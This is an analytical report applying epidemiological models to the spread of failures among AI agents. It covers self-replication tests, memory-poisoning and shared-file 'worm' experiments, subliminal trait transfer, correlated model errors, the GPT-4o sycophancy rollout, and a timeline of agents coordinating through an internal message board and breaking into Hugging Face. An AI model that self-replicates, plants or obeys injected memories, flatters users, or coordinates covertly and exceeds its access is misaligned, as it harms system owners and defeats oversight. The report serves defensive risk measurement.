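In October 2026 Anthropic published tests of whether models small enough to run without a data centre could copy themselves. Zhou and Freeman (2026) found in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, could complete the whole process. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that it reached all eight devices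 in a simulated network in four trials out of five. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

These results overstate what such a model could do outside the laboratory. The simulated devices required no password. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that Zhou and Freeman call the results an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs and that the programs had explicit orders to spread. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, in a post that Nolan quotes. His objection is strong against the claim that such a worm is imminent, but weaker against the narrower finding that a model can carry out the steps when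 told to, since an attacker would also give it orders.

Halstead and Righetti (2026) argue in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that the main obstacle to a worm on the scale of WannaCry is finding a very powerful flaw in widely used software, which is much harder than the other steps. The June prototype relied on known flaws and common mistakes such as reused passwords, so it might have spread much less in a well-maintained network.

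This obstacle may not last. In a survey of 17–21 people per round, the median expert expected AI to enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to exploit such flaws by 2031, and the median forecaster said 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because models have become much better at this work since the survey.

Slow copying would not make a replicator easy to contain. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double only every few days. If each copy made a new one every three days and stayed on its device for 30 days, it would make 10 others, so R would be 10. To bring R below 1, owners would have to clean their devices within three days of infection, on average. If the replicator ran on an open-weight model, no company could stop it for them by switching the model off. The speed of a real replicator's spread is very uncertain because the researchers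 based their estimate on one type of device and one past network of hijacked machines, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026).

### Measuring autonomy

The best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

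A time horizon measures capability, not exposure to spread. A model with a 27-hour horizon may finish a task of that length in far less time, its operator may still check it every ten minutes, and the task may involve no other agents. But longer horizons give operators a reason to check less often. If operators lengthened the interval between checks in proportion to the horizon, and nothing else changed, R would double every 3.6 months and could rise from 0.25 to 1 in just over seven months.

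Developers' records of real use measure exposure more directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step in advance to supervising the agent as it works, so the rise in automatic approval alone would exaggerate the loss of oversight.

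| Measure | Capability or exposure? |
|---|---|
| Time horizon | Capability |
| Success in self-replication tests | Capability |
| Share of actions that need no approval | Exposure, if the agent reads other agents' work |
| Time between effective checks | Exposure, if other agents read its work |
| Number of agents that read its work between checks | Exposure |

A check can be effective without involving a person. Saxton gave a very small model a list of three household devices and told it to refuse requests for any others. The model still tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list. A simple program that compared each command with the list would have blocked this one immediately, without people having to check more often.

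Human review can also come much later than operators intend. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had broken into outside systems during security tests, but the search missed some relevant records. In August 2026, the company found another incident from January. A warning based on human review could therefore have arrived far too late, though the agent wasn't necessarily spreading anything for those seven months, since its run may have ended within hours.

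**A few long runs can make a failure spread much more, even if the average run is short.** Suppose a person checks each agent only at the end of its run, and that 90% of runs last one hour while 10% last 31 hours. The average is four hours. If every run lasted four hours, a newly affected agent would have two hours left on average, and R in the earlier example would be 0.4. With the mix of short and long runs, the agent would have about 12 hours left on average, because a failure is more likely to reach an agent during a long run than a short one. R would then be 2.4. Operators should therefore track the length of their longest runs and how many other agents read the output before anyone checks it.

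## How does persistent memory affect spread?

Persistent memory can keep a failure active for longer, which gives an affected agent more chances to pass it on. Suppose an agent has four contacts a day, and each has a 5% chance of passing the failure on. If the failure disappears when the day's session ends, R = 4 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.2. If the agent saves the failure in a note and rereads it for ten days, R = 4 × 0.05 × 10 = 2. R reaches the threshold of 1 if the failure stays active for five days.

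### How often agents store and use false memories

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a document could make an assistant save an invented memory about its user. The table shows how often this happened when the model controlled its own memory.

| Model | Invented preferences and beliefs | Invented instructions for actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% |
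| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% |

These are rates for a skilled attacker, because the researchers searched for wording that worked. When attacked with a simpler method from earlier research, GPT-5.5 stored only 4.2% of the invented preferences and beliefs.

A stored memory affects behaviour only when the system retrieves it in a later session and the model acts on it. The system retrieved false memories in 90–98% of sessions on related topics but only 3–18% of sessions on unrelated ones. Over the whole sequence, from document to later behaviour, the attack succeeded in 41–74% of related sessions for preferences and beliefs, and in 3–66% for actions. In unrelated sessions, it succeeded at most 5% of the time. An operator who counts every later session as a chance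 to spread the failure will therefore overestimate R.

Tests that start with an empty memory can exaggerate the danger of false entries. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that false entries had less effect when a system already held a long history of ordinary conversations, because more entries competed for retrieval. The false entries still reached later tasks in four of the five systems.

False memories can arise without an attacker. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that agents can combine several plausible facts into a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. For example, an agent might note that a customer both moved and stopped paying in May, then store the move as the reason. Automatic checks on 391 memories from ordinary use rejected such errors inconsistently. Even a correct memory can cause a failure if an agent uses it for the wrong person. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues,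 2026) studied agents that serve several users from one shared store, where information valid for one user can contaminate another's results.

### How long false memories last

In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) counted how many bad rules survived in the memory of the coding agent Claude Code while it did unrelated work. They tried 120 cases with each of two models. With GPT-5, the rule entered memory in 60 cases and was still there in 56 after two sessions and 52 after four. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the numbers were 48, 44 and 40.

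These counts imply a loss of about 3.5% per session for GPT-5 and 4.5% for Gemini. If these rates stayed constant, a rule would last an average of 28 sessions with GPT-5 and 22 with Gemini. At one session a day, R in the opening example would be between 4 and 6. This forecast extrapolates from only four sessions. Also, nobody was looking for the bad rules, so a real operator might remove them sooner.

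Whether an error persists also depends on the type of content. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports that, across 20 models, the models tended to correct false facts on their own if the facts conflicted with what they had learned in training. They did not do this for preferences and personas, presumably because a model has no independent knowledge of what its user prefers.

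An agent can also refuse to act on a bad memory entry but leave it in place for other agents to read. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) planted an instruction to expose a private key in a file that the agent loads at the start of each session. Claude Opus 4.7 never obeyed the instruction, but it was still in the file at the end of all ten trials. GPT-5.2 sometimes obeyed at first but had removed it by the end of every trial. A test that measured only obedience would favour Opus, although its file would remain dangerous to any weaker model that read it later.

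Agents often fail to delete bad memories without losing good ones. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked agents in 24 configurations to clean up their memories. The agents removed or neutralised the bad entry in 86% of cases, but they also kept all the required good memories in only 56%. The second figure ranged from 21% to 93% across configurations. Correcting an assistant may not remove the bad entry either. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Gemini kept the old entry and stored the correction as an additional one.

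### Why clearing an agent's memory may not end an outbreak

In epidemiology, a reservoir is a place where a pathogen survives between outbreaks, as mpox does in animals. A shared file can be a reservoir for an AI failure. An affected agent writes the failure into the file, and the file keeps exposing other agents that read it, even after an operator clears the first agent's memory.

Suppose an operator clears every affected agent after one day, but each agent has already written the failure into a separate shared file. Four unaffected agents read each file per day, 5% of them adopt the failure, and the file stays in use for ten days. R is again 4 × 0.05 × 10 = 2, even though no agent carries the failure for more than a day. To bring R below 1, the operator would have to find and remove the files in less than five days on average.

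The file can also reinfect the agent that wrote it. If that agent rereads the file on each of the nine remaining days, with the same 5% chance of reinfection each time, it has a 37% chance of picking the failure up again (1 − 0.95^9). Affected agents can write the failure into new files after the old ones are cleaned, so operators need to first stop those agents from writing, then clean both the files and the memories before work resumes.

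The delay between writing a file and reading it makes the source of contamination hard to find. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) points out that one agent can write a contaminated file in one session and another can read it much later, during a scheduled task or after a restart. A filter that examines each session separately would miss the connection.

### Spread through shared files

The most detailed measurements of this route come from *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026). The study simulated 36 workflows, each with 3 to 12 people who used personal AI assistants to read, write and edit files. Each assistant had a private memory and could not message the others, so information passed between them only when one read a file that another had written. Each simulation started with one altered file, and the researchers recorded which assistants saved the goal it contained to memory.

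The experiment measured hop survival, the share of runs in which a chain of transmission reached at least a given number of hops. The first hop is from the original file to an assistant, and the second is from that assistant to another through a new file.

Many chains ended only because the simulation did. The researchers classed a chain as cut short if every assistant was already affected, or if the run ended within three time steps of the last hop. They then estimated the chance that a chain continues to the next hop:

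**continuation = further hops completed ÷ (further hops completed + chains that really stopped)**

Suppose ten chains reach the second hop. Five go on to a third, one stops, and the observation period ends before the other four do either. The uncorrected estimate of the chance of continuing is 5/10, or 50%. The corrected estimate is 5/6, or 83%, because it excludes the four unfinished chains, which give no evidence that the failure had stopped spreading.

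| Model | Assistants affected | Runs reaching hop 2 | Runs reaching hop 4 | Continuation per hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 0.98 |

At a continuation of 0.71, half of the surviving chains end every two hops. At 0.98, losing half would take more than 30 hops, but this is an extrapolation because 65 of the 69 DeepSeek chains were cut short. Unlike R, continuation can't exceed 1, because a chain continues if at least one affected assistant passes the content on.

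These results describe a deliberate attack under favourable conditions. The researchers searched separately for content that would spread in each model, which took 109 trial runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The main results also relied on an outside service that restored the content to its original form between assistants. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the only model tested without this service. In that test, the content affected 21% of assistants and reached a second hop in 30% of runs, with a continuation of 0.73. Ordinary errors have neither advantage, so these rates can't be used to predict how far such errors would spread.

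### Larger groups and long-lived files

The researchers also ran each model in three simulated groups of 30 assistants, for up to 60 time steps and with three altered files each. The content reached 60–80% of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna and 77–100% with the other models. With Luna, the spread had often stopped in the small workflows, so a test on a small team can make a failure look more contained than it would be in a large organisation. But the two sets of runs aren't directly comparable, because the larger ones had more starting files and the researchers had set them up so that several files could reach every assistant.

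Assistants affected in the first 15 steps passed the content to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others (R), depending on the model. These averages come from only 19 to 30 early cases per model, and a single assistant that affected 19 others raised the highest one. R later fell below 1 as unaffected assistants became scarce.

Spread was very uneven, as in outbreaks where most single cases die out. Across all 12 runs, 53% of affected assistants did not pass the content on, while the most active 20% caused 69% of transmissions. The three assistants that affected the most others were each the most widely read in their run.

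In one run, a file written at step 5 directly infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. Those infections and the ones that followed from them made up 22 of the run's 30. In another run, the first assistant to read an altered file didn't adopt its goal, but the file stayed in use and three later readers did. Those three and the cases that followed from them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections. In another case, spread from one starting file stopped for 23 steps and then resumed, infecting five more assistants, so an operator who declared the outbreak over after 20 quiet steps would have been wrong. The study concludes that clearing an assistant's memory would not end an outbreak, but this is an inference from how long files remained active and was not tested.

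### Encounter and conversion

For the small workflows, the study split each exposure into two steps. Encounter is the chance that the next file an unaffected assistant reads carries the content. Conversion is the chance that the assistant then adopts the goal. Encounter ranged from 0.18 to 0.55 across the models and conversion from 0.69 to 1.00, so encounter was the main limit on spread.

At the lowest values of encounter (0.18) and conversion (0.69), about 12% of reads lead to adoption. Raising conversion to 1.00 increases this to 18%, while raising encounter to 0.55 increases it to 38%. In the larger groups, the number of affected assistants rose by about one every two steps, as one would expect if growth depended on how often people exchanged files.

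How often agents encounter the content depends partly on the model. If affected agents often leave it out of what they write, fewer files carry it and fewer agents read it. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced the goal in 83–86% of the files they wrote after adopting it, about twice the rate of the other two models. A test that shows an agent a contaminated file and records its reaction measures only conversion. Operators also need to test how often an affected agent puts the failure into its next, unrelated piece of work.

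### How content changes as agents reword it

Agents summarise what they read before they store it, and errors can grow in the process. Chen and colleagues give the example of a payment instruction that is valid only until 30 June. If the agent saves the payment details without the date, it may send money to an obsolete account in July. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which stored notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had. A later agent that sees only the note can't tell that the user was unsure.

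Repeated rewriting can also damage useful memories, according to *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026). In one test, agents that could choose what to do with their records mostly kept the originals, and they outperformed agents that had to merge theirs into summaries. Keeping the originals would also let investigators compare a distorted note with its source.

Rewording can stop a failure from spreading if it removes the part that makes agents pass it on. In the shared-file study, 98% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistants adopted the goal, but only 71% also kept enough of the instructions to spread it. Without the outside service, omission was a bigger obstacle than rewording. Affected assistants left the content out of 32% of their files at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third. When they included it, they copied the instructions word for word 72–80%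 of the time. That content came from a search for wording that agents would repeat, so ordinary mistakes probably change more as they spread.

### Memory indicators

The survival time of bad entries is the most direct measure of how much memory adds to R. Operators can plant harmless test entries and count how many remain after each session. Entries that remain when the test ends need the same correction as chains cut short, or the estimate will be too low. Operators should also record how often the system retrieves each entry. If an entry survives for 25 sessions, five of them on its topic, and the system retrieves it in 95% of related sessions and 10% of unrelated ones, it would influence at most about seven sessions (5 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.10).

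A sudden rise in survival time after a software update would be a useful warning because it can come before any failure has spread. Default settings can have a large effect on survival time. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the agent's automatic memory is on by default in local sessions, and routine clean-up deletes old transcripts but not memory files.

The share of agents with unscreened memory measures how many can store a failure without a check by a person or program. It is probably high among coding agents. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven and found only one, Gemini CLI, that holds extracted memories for human review before storing them. Even Gemini CLI lets the model edit some memory files directly. Two of the eleven deliberately save nothing between sessions.

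Screening memory entries reduces spread in the same way as vaccination. If R is 2 without screening, and 60% of agents have a screen that catches 90% of bad entries, R falls to 2 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.92. If the screen catches only 20%, R is 1.76. The same screen could plausibly have either catch rate, depending on the failure. In the shared-file study, an inexpensive classifier flagged all 104 memory lists that contained the spreading instructions, but only one of five that contained just a false belief. Operators should therefore measure the catch rate separately for planted instructions and ordinary errors.

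Operators can use the number of readers per file to decide which files to check first. They should track the most widely read files and how long each stays in use, because an average would hide the one file that causes most of an outbreak. The number of readers per file is better at showing where a failure would spread than at predicting whether it will. Across the 36 small workflows, it had almost no correlation with the share of assistants affected.

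The time from infection to onward transmission determines how long operators have to respond, and R alone doesn't show it. In the larger groups, the median time was 10 steps, and the middle half of cases fell between 7 and 16. Early estimates tend to be too short because the slowest transmissions haven't happened yet, so operators shouldn't use them to decide when an outbreak is over.

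## How do shared model weights affect spread?

A flaw in shared weights can make many agents fail on the same kind of input, even if the agents never interact. Shared weights can also make it easier for agents to pick up failures from one another.

### Failing together without contact

Reid and colleagues call common-cause failure among similar models "monoculture collapse". A shared flaw makes failures bunch together without changing their average number. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, so that 10 fail on an average day. If they fail independently, the daily number stays fairly close to 10, and 50 failures in one day would practically never happen. If they always fail together, none fail on 99 days out of 100 and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day. An operator watching for a month would then have a 74% chance of seeing no failures.

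Real models fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models:

**joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. The table applies the formula to an agent that errs on 10% of tasks and a checking model that errs on 5%.

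| Correlation between errors | Tasks on which both err |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% |
| 0.69 (the maximum for these error rates) | 5% |

When the two models' failures overlap as much as possible, the agent has also failed every time the checker does, so ten times as many errors get through as when the failures are independent. Neither model has become less accurate, so testing each one separately would not reveal the difference.

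### The monoculture argument

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) examines what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole crop if every plant is alike. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that an algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a comparable shock.

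In their model, two firms hire from the same applicants, and each can use its own judgement or a shared, more accurate algorithm. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, so the firm that hires second takes the next person on the list, even when a fresh judgement might have corrected a mistake in it. Under some conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would have hired better people if neither had used it. Operators of AI agents could face a similar problem, since each has good reason to choose the best model even if that makes the whole population of agents more fragile.

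*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to systems that differ but share components. It measured the effect by dividing the observed rate at which all systems fail the same person by the rate expected if they failed independently. For the agent and checker above, a correlation of 0.36 gives a ratio of almost 6.

In their experiments, sharing training data reliably raised this ratio. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. Failures were more alike when developers trained only a simple new output stage than when they retrained the model itself. Two agents built on the same model may therefore share fewer failures if their developers have modified it heavily. However, these experiments used much older models than today's agents do.

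### How alike are the errors of different models?

Using models from several companies doesn't make their errors fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and 349 models' answers on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with the 33% and 13% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

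Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after accounting for those similarities. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of cases where both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. An analyst who counted companies would have treated this pair as two independent models.

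Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth:

**effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)**

The panel had nine models from seven families, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.39, making it equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise this above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of the questions were ambiguous, but that probably doesn't fully explain the shared errors, because the equivalent figure for human annotators was 5.8 independent votes.

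Average correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs. The estimate is rough because there were so few problems, and errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern as a flaw shared by the models. On a set of science questions, all the models failed together more often when Chen asked the questions without answer choices, which matters because agents rarely choose from a list.

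Switching to another model family reduces the correlation, but often only slightly. In a smaller set of 15 models, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them, or 0.40 and 0.38 on harder questions. Gorbett and colleagues found a larger drop, from 0.36 to 0.26, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint errors also depend on how accurate each model is, and the share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models. An operator choosing a checking model should therefore consider its accuracy at least as carefully as its maker.

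### The GPT-4o update: no gradual approach

The overly agreeable version of GPT-4o had reached all its users before OpenAI recognised the problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the process took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports 500 million active users.

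The change was sudden, so any warning had to come from tests before the release, and those gave conflicting results. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. People often like flattery, so the behaviour that made the update harmful could also raise its user ratings. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but would not have given a clearer warning if OpenAI had kept relying on the same ratings.

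OpenAI also believes the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. Developers therefore need to test the finished model for each behaviour they want to rule out. If nobody has thought to test for a particular failure, the only early sign may be vague unease among experienced testers.

### Do traits pass more easily between copies of one model?

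The clearest evidence comes from subliminal learning, in which one model acquires a trait from another through training data that appears unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They remove everything except the numbers from its answers, then train a "student" model on those numbers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes chooses cats.

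Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely required teacher and student to share a base model, the version from which developers make more specialised ones. Later work has mostly found that the effect is much weaker, but not absent, when the base models differ. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number sequences. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tried many combinations of small models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether a skill, counting letters, could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

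| Study | Same base model | Different model family |
|---|---|---|
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* | Student names cats in 57–80% of answers | A few percent |
| Tang and colleagues | Clear effect in 97% of runs, typically 35 percentage points | Clear effect in 14% of runs, typically 2.5 points |
| *Beyond Owls* | Accuracy rises by 17 or 33 points, depending on the set-up | No clear effect (9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control) |

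A likely reason is that each model represents a trait partly in its own way. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the internal pattern for a trait helped predict the same model's output much more reliably than another model's.

The effect may also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small add-on, and that it often weakened when the student's instructions changed. Tang and colleagues found it after training all the weights, but in a very small model. A different base model doesn't guarantee protection either. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which traits passed between model families through ordinary text.

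Subliminal learning requires training, so it can't explain an outbreak among agents that only exchange messages. Each generation of spread takes as long as training and releasing a new model. But if a new model picks up a trait from an older one, every agent that switches to the new model gets the trait at once, so a single transmission between models becomes a common cause for thousands of agents. The trait could be dangerous. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* reports that subliminal learning passed a tendency to delete files from one agent to another.

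In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) found a related effect that needs only messages. They arranged six copies of one small model in a chain, each passing a message to the next. They told the first copy to favour a number that the model associates with an animal, such as 613 with lions, and to spread its preference for that number. Afterwards they asked each agent for its favourite animal and discarded the few conversations that had mentioned the animal by name.

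With the most effective number, the first agent named lions 1,386 times as often as usual, and the sixth named them 9.4 times as often. These figures overstate the effect of the hidden link, because conversations about random numbers also made the agents name lions more often. Compared with random numbers, the chosen numbers raised the rate 20-fold on average in the first agent and about twofold in the sixth. By the end of the chain, the effect was still statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested.

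The researchers also looked for numbers that made the model more or less truthful. In a three-agent chain, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions differed by less than two percentage points between the best and worst numbers. This is weak evidence that serious failures could spread this way. The chain also can't show whether the bias would grow in a larger network, because each agent could pass it to only one other agent, which limits R to 1.

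The association between number and animal is specific to each model. An agent running a different model might therefore repeat the number without acquiring the preference, and a later copy of the original model could still acquire the preference from that number. Weckbecker and colleagues did not test chains that mix models, so it is unclear how much mixing would limit the spread. A monitor that searched the messages for mentions of lions would find nothing, whether or not the chain mixed models.

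### How much does diversity help?

Suppose an affected agent would pass a failure to three others if all its contacts ran the same model as it does, but to only 0.6 if they all ran different models. If there are n equally common model families and agents meet at random, a share 1/n of contacts are with the same family, so:

**R = 3 × 1/n + 0.6 × (1 − 1/n)**

| Number of equal families | R | R if the failure can't cross between models |
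|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.375 |

With four model families, the failure can become widespread only if it sometimes crosses from one family to another, and even a low rate of crossing can be enough.

The table assumes that all families have equal shares. If one of four families has 70% of agents and the others have 10% each, R is about 2.1, which is worse than with two equal families. The table also assumes random mixing, which may be even more optimistic. If each company standardises on one model and its agents mostly read each other's work, 80% of contacts might be within the same family. R would then be about 2.5 (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.6), however many families the wider market contains.

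Diversity among model families also makes common-cause failures more frequent but less likely to affect every agent. Suppose each family has a 10% chance of containing a particular flaw. If every agent uses the same family, there is a 10% chance that all of them have the flaw. If agents are split equally among four independent families, there is a 34% chance that at least one family has it, but only a 0.01% chance that all four do. The evidence on correlated errors suggests that real families are far from independent, so the chance that all four share a flaw is probably much higher than 0.01%.

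### Is a single model easier to correct?

A provider can correct a hosted model for every customer at once, so a monoculture may also be easier to repair. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that relying on one hiring algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because the results depend on a single ranking.

The GPT-4o case partly supports this, because one company restored the old version everywhere in about a day, whereas a flaw in four companies' models would have needed four separate repairs. But the same central control had also allowed the company to deliver the flawed update to everyone in two days.

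Stopping a failure that spreads between agents also takes a larger cut in correction time in a monoculture. If the monoculture's R is 3, operators or the provider must cut the average time to correction by more than two-thirds to bring R below 1. With four equal families, R is 1.2, and a cut of just over a sixth is enough. If one of the four providers instead made its models immune to the failure, R would fall to 1.05, and if two did, it would fall to 0.9. Two providers could therefore stop the spread without the other two, though agents already affected would still need correcting.

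A central fix may not reach every agent. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that some teams keep old model versions running because new ones break their agents' workflows.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining several algorithms into one shared system, which could keep the benefits of diversity, though they are unsure whether this is practical. Chen's results suggest this approach has a limit, because a system that selects or votes among models' answers can't be right when every model is wrong.

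### What to measure

**Operators should track the share of contacts that connect agents running the same model.** Market share is a rough substitute, and estimates differ on which company leads. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic at 32% of business use in mid-2025, OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20%. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* cites a survey of 100 large companies in which OpenAI had 56% of spending. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports shares of 41% for Anthropic and 39% for OpenAI among US business customers of the payments company Ramp in May 2026.

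These sources measure different things, but all suggest that a few providers dominate. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that most of the 30 agents it examined relied mainly on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and only nine explicitly let users choose between providers. If providers had Menlo's shares and contacts were random, a little over a fifth of contacts would be between agents from the same provider, and R in the example would be about 1.2. Inside a company that uses one model, nearly all contacts would be between agents from the same provider. Operators should therefore count model versions in their own logs and track how many agents will switch to a new version on the same day. That number is known before the switch, and it is the maximum size of a sudden failure like GPT-4o's.

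**The joint failure rate shows how much protection a second model adds.** Operators can measure it by giving every model the same sample of real tasks and counting how often each pair fails together and how often all of them do. This normally requires knowing the right answers. As a partial substitute, Gorbett and colleagues ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. In tests of models' written answers, this check revealed 30% to 78% of shared errors, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. It can't detect the rest, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

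**Cross-model adoption rates show whether a failure can spread beyond the model family where it started.** For each pair of models, operators can show one model the output of an affected agent that runs on the other, then record how often the first model adopts the failure. They need to test both directions, because Tang and colleagues found that subliminal transfer between two models could be much stronger in one direction than in the other. Testing one model from each of four families takes 16 combinations per failure, including each model paired with itself.

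Small changes in these rates can push R above 1. In the example with four equal families, R stays below 1 only if an affected agent whose contacts all ran other models would pass the failure to less than a third of an agent on average. Raising that average from 0.3 to 0.4 would raise R from 0.98 to 1.05, even if market shares and the spread within each family stayed the same.

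## What was visible before the AI agent incidents of 2026?

OpenAI had signs of trouble two months before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May. One OpenAI team had noticed, and an alert in late June led responders to the notes. But agents also set up message boards on more than ten public websites that year, and OpenAI has found no other attack as serious as the Hugging Face break-in. The boards were therefore only weak evidence that a major break-in was coming, though they were good evidence that agents were misbehaving.

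### The weeks before the Hugging Face attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant them to work separately, but they could all write to an internal service that supplied software packages, and they used it as a message board.

Two accounts appeared on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of agents' runs, almost all from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's technical report goes back to the spring. Together they give this sequence, with times in UTC:

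| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file. Other agents start finding such notes the next day. |
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the board. |
| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym are using a board to help one another. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
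| 4 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage of the shared service. |
| 6 July | OpenAI switches to a fresh copy of the service, which wipes the messages. |
| 7 July | Testing resumes with at least tens of thousands of agents. |
| 8 July | Agents start a new board. About five hours later, another agent starts the one that becomes the main board. |
| 10 July | OpenAI launches more agents. One agent posts working login details for Hugging Face accounts. |
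| 11 July | OpenAI launches another batch. Agents break into Hugging Face's servers. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents. |
| 19 July | An alert about other agent activity prompts OpenAI to investigate. It finds the link to Hugging Face the next day. |

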